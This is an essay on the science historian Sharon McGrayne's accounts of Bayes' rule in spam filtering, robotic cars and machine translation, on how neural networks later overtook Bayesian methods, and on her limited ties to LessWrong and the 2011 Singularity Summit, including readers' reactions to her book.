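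The one documented link to Bletchley Park is Jack Good, Turing's wartime statistical assistant. Sahami and colleagues cite a 1965 book by Good for the naive Bayes classifier, and two of the paper's four authors, Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, had visited him in 1987 after reading another of his books. But Heckerman recalls being amazed that Good's thinking was so similar to theirs, which suggests that they had arrived at much of it on their own. They came to the spam filter from medical diagnosis, and their paper does not cite Turing. McGrayne can fairly say that the codebreaking and the filter used similar methods and that Good knew people who worked on each, but nobody has shown that the codebreaking led to the filter.

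She oversimplified what happened next. She wrote in Mètode that mornings spent wading through Viagra ads ended when Microsoft received a patent for Bayesian spam filters in 2000. According to Heckerman, Microsoft pulled the filter from a trial version of its email program after a greeting-card company sued, and didn't ship it until 2002. Also, the method that had worked best in his team's tests was a *support vector machine*, which isn't Bayesian. It looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, and a colleague then converted its scores into probabilities.

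Hayden's complaint about the loose use of "Bayes" also applies to spam filters, and Heckerman has a similar "pet peeve". A spam filter gets its prior by counting old messages, so Fisher would have had little reason to object.

### Robots, cars and translation

McGrayne's fullest statement on AI is *Why Bayes Rules*, a short article published in Scientific American in May 2011. Google's robotic cars had by then driven themselves for thousands of miles in northern California, and she called Bayes' rule the cornerstone of some of the most sophisticated robotics projects in the world. She attributed the view that Bayes was "revolutionizing robotics" to Sebastian Thrun, who was well placed to know but not neutral, since he directed both Stanford's AI laboratory and Google's car project.

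She describes the car as starting with maps and updating them from its sensors. In the simplest case, the car might start with equal probabilities of being in the left or right lane. If its laser then detects a curb at a distance four times as probable from the right lane, the odds that the car is in that lane rise from even to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. As the car drives on, the uncertainty grows again until the next reading.

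In Mètode she adds that the car uses this to calculate what is probably the safest way to drive. Bayes' rule can't do that alone. The car can use it to estimate that there is a 2% chance of a pedestrian behind a parked van, but someone still has to decide how much delay that risk justifies.

Machine translation gets only a mention in her list of uses, but it was a good example at the time. Statistical translation programs looked for the English sentence that maximized

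P(foreign sentence | English sentence) × P(English sentence)

The second factor is a prior, which measures how likely anyone is to write that English sentence at all. Programmers estimated it from large collections of English text and called it the language model.

McGrayne was optimistic about computers and AI. She reported Google's hopes that robotic cars would halve road deaths, save energy and free commuters' time. Her articles, the ISHI interview and the published descriptions of the Google and Microsoft talks contain nothing about the risks of advanced AI, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or regulation. The descriptions are only about a paragraph long, so she may have discussed these topics in the talks themselves.

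### What has changed since

Translation, driving and language systems now mainly use neural networks. Engineers train these by *gradient descent*, which means measuring the network's error on a batch of examples, slightly adjusting each of its millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeating. This usually produces one setting of those numbers. A full Bayesian treatment would assign a probability to every possible setting, which would take far too much computation for networks of that size. Some parts of these systems still use Bayesian methods, for instance to track a vehicle's position.

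In 1996 Helm presented Bayesian networks as the remedy for neural networks' need for more data than anyone was likely to have. Heckerman explains why neural networks later overtook them. Prior knowledge gives the older methods an advantage when data are scarce, but it is never perfect, and with enough data its flaws hold them back. People had little data in the emergencies McGrayne describes, whereas the companies that build language models have a large part of the internet.

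A network might learn to follow Bayes' rule even if nobody designed it to. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested this on five families of language models by comparing the probabilities they gave to statements before and after seeing evidence. Larger and more capable models came closer to the theorem. But Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when tested on whether they were self-consistent and whether they could reach a known correct posterior. The two results are compatible, since larger models can follow the rule more closely and still violate it.

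## What are her ties to the rationalist community?

McGrayne's documented ties to the rationalist community are slight. The *rationalist community* is a group of people around LessWrong who study reasoning and, in many cases, the risks of advanced AI. One of them summarized her book in August 2011, and that October she spoke at a conference run by an institute close to the community. LessWrong readers also argued about her book and her Google talk. She seems to have said nothing in public about the community or the institute.

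### Why Bayes' rule matters to LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, treats Bayes' rule as the standard for all sound reasoning, including reasoning that involves no statistics. He told an interviewer that explaining how people could become more rational is hugely complicated, because their errors need fixing one at a time. He said it is easier to explain what a person is trying to do when trying to be rational, and that Bayes' theorem is a large part of the answer.

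His essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* shows what that standard requires. Suppose a light flashes red 50% of the time, blue 30% and green 20%, and you spread a dollar of play money over the colors before each flash. If you win whatever you bet on the color that flashes, bets of 50, 30 and 20 cents earn 38 cents a round on average. Putting the whole dollar on red earns 50 cents on average, so this prize rewards people for exaggerating their confidence.

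Yudkowsky wants a score that is highest, on average, when you state your true probabilities. He also wants two predictions to earn the same total whether you score them separately or together. If you give green 60% on the first flash and then blue 25% on the second, you have given the pair 60% × 25%, or 15%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the score is the logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened. He measures it in decibels, the same scale as Turing's decibans. Someone who is 99% sure of something loses 0.04 decibels if it is true and 20 if it is false.

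By this standard, people who say they are "98% sure" should be wrong about twice in a hundred such claims. The codebreakers and actuaries McGrayne describes used Bayes' rule for particular jobs, whereas Yudkowsky wants people to apply it to their everyday beliefs. He concedes that not all Bayesian researchers accept his wider argument.

A LessWrong commenter traced the community's preference for Bayes to Yudkowsky's work on AI. A statistician can judge which method suits a problem, but an AI can't do this unless someone first turns that judgment into rules. Bayes' rule applies to every problem of inference, whereas a frequentist method could be disastrous, the commenter wrote, if programmers gave it to an AI without fully understanding where it applies.

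The AI would still need a prior. One of the commenter's suggestions was *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's prior for each extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable. No computer can carry out this calculation in full, so somebody has to choose an approximation, which again requires human discretion. The argument also assumes that programmers write an AI's rules of inference by hand, which is not how language models are made.

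### Muehlhauser's summary of her book

Luke Muehlhauser wrote the August 2011 summary. Nikola Danaylov, who interviews people about the future of technology, noted in *Luke Muehlhauser* (2012) that Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute by January 2012. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran the Singularity Summit.

Muehlhauser called McGrayne's book "fun" and set out to retell its stories rather than review it. He linked to her Google talk and advertised the next Summit, telling readers that she would speak there and that ticket prices would rise after August 31.

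It is mostly a digest and appears faithful. His account of the Dreyfus case is more accurate than the one McGrayne gave ISHI, because he mentions that the court at Rennes convicted Dreyfus again. He ends with two reasons for the rule's success, that it gives "the mathematically correct response to new evidence" and that it works. The first reason matters most to Yudkowsky, but McGrayne gave ISHI only the second.

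Readers corrected several details, though without the book in hand they couldn't always tell whether McGrayne or Muehlhauser had made a mistake. Muehlhauser had described Turing's ban as about the smallest change in evidence that a person can sense, but a reader pointed out that this is the deciban. One deciban raises a probability from 50% to about 56%, while a ban raises it to 91%.

Another reader objected when Muehlhauser credited Bayes for Nate Silver's correct predictions of the winner in 49 states in the 2008 presidential election. The reader said that the betting market Intrade had done equally well, and that Silver's method was just an intelligently weighted average of polls.

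A third reader objected to the use of John Tukey's election forecasts. Tukey called his method "borrowing strength", which the reader took to mean *empirical Bayes* and considered an entirely different approach. That goes too far, because empirical Bayes uses the same formula but estimates the prior from the data. Whether Tukey was a Bayesian therefore depends on which of Hayden's meanings of "Bayes" you choose.

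### The Singularity Summit

McGrayne spoke in a half-hour slot on October 16, 2011, the second day of the Summit in New York. Her talk had the same title as Muehlhauser's post, "A History of Bayes' Theorem". The speaker before her argued that a planet-wide AI might grow out of financial trading. The novelist David Brin spoke after her and gave advice on defending science to religious skeptics.

Some speakers were much closer to the institute. Yudkowsky had spoken the day before about how an AI that rewrites itself could keep to its original rules. The investor Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, sat on the institute's board, according to Technoverse Blog's *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011* (2011). Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, offered during his appearance to match $100,000 in donations.

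McGrayne's talk was a version of her usual history, judging by Technoverse Blog's short account. She described "food fights" among statisticians that had lasted until recently, and said that people in the 1950s thought using Bayes was un-American. She also told the Air France story, crediting Metron with finding the flight recorder after others had failed.

The un-American story seems to have been exaggerated as it was retold. In Muehlhauser's summary of the book, one government statistician half-jokingly calls a colleague un-American for being a Bayesian. The blogger may have presented that joke as a general attitude, or McGrayne may have done so on stage.

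Another attendee, who described himself as a bit of a math history nerd, wrote a much harsher account on his blog. He enjoyed the first 15 minutes, but said that by the end McGrayne was "unable to articulate what the Bayes Theorem is". He found the question session painful and thought half the audience understood the theorem better than she did. He wrote that she should have admitted at the start to researching the anecdotes without really understanding the mathematics.

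Either she left out her usual disclaimer in New York or he missed it. His complaint is one person's impression, and he was scathing about several other speakers too. But it is plausible, because McGrayne usually introduced the rule to people who hardly knew it, and many at the Summit had come for technical detail about AI and probability.

A video of the talk went online within weeks, and Danaylov (2011) included it in *The Complete 2011 Singularity Summit Video Collection* on December 1. It is also in LessWrong's *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, but only because a reader noticed it was missing. Volunteers there offered to transcribe several Summit talks, including Ray Kurzweil's and Stephen Wolfram's, but not hers.

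The 32-minute video of McGrayne on psychologist John Kruschke's blog, Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, may be the same recording. It is about the right length, but Kruschke posted it six months after the Summit, and by then she had also spoken at Microsoft and several universities.

### Was she a member or a guest?

The invitation is weak evidence that McGrayne shared the institute's views. Its program also included a researcher who regrows human muscle, an economist worried about stagnation and the quiz champion Ken Jennings. Only the title of Yudkowsky's talk mentioned "friendly" AI, his term for AI that is safe for people.

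In McGrayne's own list of talks, the Summit looks like one stop on a book tour. A week earlier she had spoken at a public library in Covington, Washington. She names the Singularity Institute as the Summit's host without comment. She also didn't discuss the institute's main concern, the risks of advanced AI, in her articles or her ISHI interview.

No known episode of Muehlhauser's podcast, *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*, features McGrayne, and her list, which includes other podcast and radio interviews from 2011, doesn't mention one. She would have been an odd choice for the show. Skeptic Ink described it in 2012 as a finished run of 90 episodes in which Muehlhauser interviewed philosophers. Secular Frontier's *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* (2010) lists its subjects as the philosophy of religion and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

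### What LessWrong readers made of her

The most critical reader in *[LINK] Google Talks*, the LessWrong thread about her Google talk, was "unimpressed" by the book and wrote that a person could finish it without understanding the theorem well enough to use it. The viewer who had passed on McGrayne's disclaimer replied that she was a journalist writing a history.

That is a fair answer about the book's purpose, but even readers who liked her stories wanted more mathematics. One enjoyed the book's amusing details and learned more about Laplace and Jack Good, but thought some graphs or examples would have helped. Another, who had read only Muehlhauser's summary, asked for a simple worked example.

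The critic also complained that McGrayne treats priors as if they were always uniform, or equal for every possibility. But her stories include priors that aren't uniform. In Muehlhauser's summary, Norman Rasmussen estimates the risk of a nuclear accident before any nuclear power plant has had one by combining equipment failure rates with expert opinions. The critic may still be right that McGrayne doesn't explain the different kinds of priors.

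The complaint that she ignores philosophy is also only partly right. Muehlhauser retells her story of an economist who in 1950 asked the statistician David Blackwell for the probability of another world war within five years. Blackwell, who was not yet a Bayesian, replied that the question made no sense, because the answer was either 0 or 1 and they would know which in five years. The exchange illustrates the philosophical dispute between frequentists and Bayesians. But she doesn't take Yudkowsky's further step, from statistics to reasoning in general, and LessWrong readers would miss it.

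One reader of the summary asked why it didn't mention E. T. Jaynes or Richard Cox, and Garrett criticized the book for the same omission. Both matter to this community because they offer reasons to trust Bayes' rule that don't depend on how well it has worked in practice. Cox, for instance, argued from consistency requirements, such as that two valid ways of working out the same answer must agree.

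Jaynes worked on how to choose priors. His *maximum entropy* method chooses the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what you know. If you know only that a die has six faces, each face gets 1/6. If you also know that its rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the method assigns a probability of about 35% to a six and about 5% to a one. Uniform priors are the special case in which you know only the possible outcomes. The defense that McGrayne was writing history is weaker here, because Cox and Jaynes are part of that history.

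The longest argument was about whether the feud between Bayesians and frequentists was real. One LessWrong member had shared Muehlhauser's post with a chat group, mostly of computer science students, and reported that it irritated them. One of them accused Yudkowsky of trying to "create strange conflicts even where they don't exist". They particularly disliked the line that Laplace "converted to frequentism" at 62. Muehlhauser had explained that Laplace found the two approaches gave much the same results when data were plentiful, which sounds more like a reason for a practical choice than for a change in belief.

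Muehlhauser replied that the content was McGrayne's, not LessWrong's, and that her book was full of venomous quotations that anyone could look up in the original articles. Another reader rejected the first point, arguing that someone who paraphrases a book for a new audience is also an author and is responsible for the result.

The quotations show that Fisher and others were hostile, but not that the hostility lasted. The member who had passed on the complaints said people were mostly over the fights by then. A commenter who remembered his professors treating Jaynes as an outlier thought only small minorities still hated either method and most people didn't care. A graduate student had heard professors express mild doubts about Bayes, but never disdain.

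One of LessWrong's defenders answered that scientists who use whatever works are not half Bayesian and half frequentist, just as people who eat both meat and vegetables are not half vegetarian. On this view, the many scientists who don't care about the dispute have no position in it, so their indifference doesn't settle it. McGrayne sounded closer to the skeptics when she told ISHI that statisticians now pick whichever method suits the problem.
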